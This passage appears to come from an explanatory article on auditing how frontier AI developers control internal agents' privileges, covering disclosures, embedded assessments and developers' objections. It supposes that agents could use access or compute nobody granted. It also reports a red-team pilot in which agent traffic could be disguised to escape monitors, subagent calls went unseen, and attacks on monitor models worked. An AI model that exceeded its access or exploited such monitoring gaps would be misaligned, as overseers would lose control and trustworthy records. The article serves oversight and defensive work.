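- Employees can work on the company's secure systems and learn how teams really operate, but outsiders may think the company is "marking one's own homework".
- An outside firm looks more independent, but needs more sensitive information to leave the company, and may hope to sell it other services.
- A mixed team keeps an internal head of audit, who brings in specialists for particular reviews.

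Gomez and colleagues think the mixed arrangement offers the most flexibility, partly because the head of audit can keep the most sensitive material inside the company and give the specialists validated answers. METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk similarly relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions. Relying on the company's answers is a poor way to check grants, because the specialist has only the company's word that the grant log matches the live settings.

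Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year, but grants last eight hours, so the auditor has to rely on old records that the company may not have kept. If a company keeps its logs for only the six months that the AI Act will require, an auditor who arrives in January to review the previous year could find that everything from January to June is gone. The company needs to keep grant and use records for at least the interval between audits plus the time the audit takes.

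More frequent audits would shorten that gap, but the interviews and document requests would take engineers and safety staff away from their work. Gomez and colleagues suggest quarterly audits mainly after serious incidents or for the highest-risk areas. Continuous auditing, in which software checks records as they arrive, suits access records better than most other evidence because a program can match each new privilege with a grant.

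### What developers could publish

People who will never see an internal audit can still read public disclosures. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. Besides answering the questions described earlier, developers would explain how they stress-tested their safeguards, how internal models relate to released ones, and roughly how many employees can use the internal models. The paper suggests updating benchmark scores with each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

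Publication can expose proprietary workflows or help attackers evade safeguards. The disclosure paper therefore recommends giving the public a high-level summary and giving regulators or trusted third parties the details through confidential channels. The paper acknowledges that this can't remove the risk to a company's reputation, since a regulator may dislike what it reads.

The same arrangement could cover privileges, which the proposed questions leave out. A public summary might include the number of internal agents that can write to training data, the number that hold that access permanently, and the share of their grants that a person approved. A regulator could receive the list of accounts and the policy behind each one. None of this would reveal the training data itself, but a list of the agents with access to it would help an attacker and should stay out of the public summary.

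A detailed disclosure gives readers a specific claim to test and perhaps makes the company more careful about what it claims. But it is still the company's own statement, so somebody has to compare it with the records.

### Outsiders with employee-like access

In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of an employee who does comparable work. Charnock and colleagues, in the paper on such assessments led by the research organisation GovAI, want them to cover the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of models. For permissions, they list five kinds of evidence that evaluators could examine:

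| Artifact | What the evaluator would examine | Nearest equivalent in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal system access records | The infrastructure and data that agents can actually reach | The live settings of train-store-3 |
| Agent permission configurations | The tools and access that agents have, including permitted websites | The role "store contributor" and the agent's tool set |
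| Permission change records | How increases are requested, approved and reviewed | Request 5531, Reyes's approval and the grant |
| Runtime policy engines | The rules that allow or block an action, or ask for confirmation | A rule that approves requests citing an open ticket |
| Compute credential provisioning | Whether agents could get computing power they were not granted, and how the company tracks use | Credentials for starting training runs |

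This list comes much closer than the legal duties to covering grants of privileges and the reasons for them. With the first three artifacts, an evaluator could reconstruct the grants, compare them with the live settings and read the justification for each increase in privileges. To check the justifications, the evaluator would still need the tickets and the original instructions, which are not on the list.

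As far as Charnock and colleagues knew, nobody had tried this when their paper appeared in September 2026. They say it is unclear how assessments of security controls and permissions would work in practice, and they expect developers to be reluctant because a list of access controls and network restrictions is itself sensitive.

In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The monitoring missed all calls by subagents, and changing a single setting could make an agent's traffic appear to come from a source that the monitors did not cover. Simple attacks on the monitoring models also worked reliably, even when a monitor had been warned about them.

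The pilot shows that an outsider can find gaps in records that insiders have missed, and METR said one of the flaws was "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The pilot is not evidence of how well Anthropic controls its agents' privileges, because a monitor could cover every action and an agent could still use access that nobody had approved.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would host an embedded team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft gave general support, and the AI Evaluator Forum set out minimum conditions for credible assessments. The two completed assessments that the GovAI-led paper describes,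 METR's pilot and the Hugging Face investigation, predate these promises. The promises make access more likely, but they are not evidence of what any developer's permission records contain.

The agreement for each assessment will determine how useful the assessment is. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to request any further information, and developers to give a reason for each refusal. They recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, and continuous assessment because permissions and tools change between visits. If a developer did not fix a serious problem, evaluators could take it to the board or, in the worst cases, to a government body.

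Continuous access would also make it harder for a company to hide its agents' excess privileges from evaluators. With scheduled visits, the company could remove those privileges beforehand and restore them the following week, and an evaluator would notice only in the permission change records. Unannounced visits, which inspectors already use in food safety and nuclear safeguards, would also make this harder.

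### Developers' objections and the proposed answers

Security is probably the most serious objection to letting outsiders inspect access records. A list of which agents can reach the model weights, and through which accounts, would be very valuable to an intruder. Charnock and colleagues respond that reading such records on site is safer than sending them out or giving access over the internet. Banks supervised by the European Central Bank give inspectors read-only access and a lockable room. In American patent cases, experts read source code on the owner's secured computers and cannot take copies, and every inspection is logged.

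Evaluators are also principals, and their access creates the same problems as anyone else's. The company should give each evaluator a named account with no more access than the assessment needs, log the account's use, and remove it afterwards. Evaluators should not be able to change the records they inspect.

Developers also worry about trade secrets, since people who work in an office overhear conversations and learn how engineers solve problems. Confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor partly address this concern. Some senior US bank examiners already face a one-year restriction on working for banks they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer's own employees may be free to move directly to a rival, so a restricted evaluator could be the smaller risk.

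A company that can redact a report may also remove embarrassing findings. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. These limits improve on earlier practice. METR notes that its broader report on frontier risk, which includes results from the Anthropic pilot, omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

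Some proposed agreements include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing that the assessment took place. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the public would then learn the least about assessments with the most damaging findings.

Access logs also contain information about employees. They show when Reyes signed in, how many requests she approved and how quickly. A manager or journalist could use them to judge her work. Internal messages, which might explain an approval, can contain much more personal material. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere if evaluators can read their messages. A company could replace names in the grant log with consistent labels, so that an evaluator can see that one person approved 400 requests but not who that person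 was. The evaluator would need the person's name only for the few cases that required an interview.

Limits on what evaluators may keep protect employees and trade secrets. The proposed agreements would set rules for deleting evaluators' notes or placing them in escrow with a third party. But if the rules required deleting everything, nobody could later check whether the company had changed the records after the evaluators left. To allow that check, an evaluator could keep the grant log's root hash as a checkpoint, without keeping any of the entries.

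Legal risk is harder to remove. An American court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, so a developer has reason to fear that an evaluator's findings could be disclosed in a lawsuit. The agreement can require evaluators to notify the developer of a demand for documents and to seek confidential treatment, but it can't override a court order. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that hosts one takes on a risk its competitors can avoid. Charnock and colleagues think developers will have to accept much of this risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything damaging would provide no assurance.

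Assessments also take the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff, and few organisations are qualified to carry them out. Standard contracts and a single liaison at the company would reduce the work of arranging an assessment. The first assessment of permissions would probably take longer than METR's three weeks if the company had to connect its records of requests, approvals and changes before anyone could compare them.
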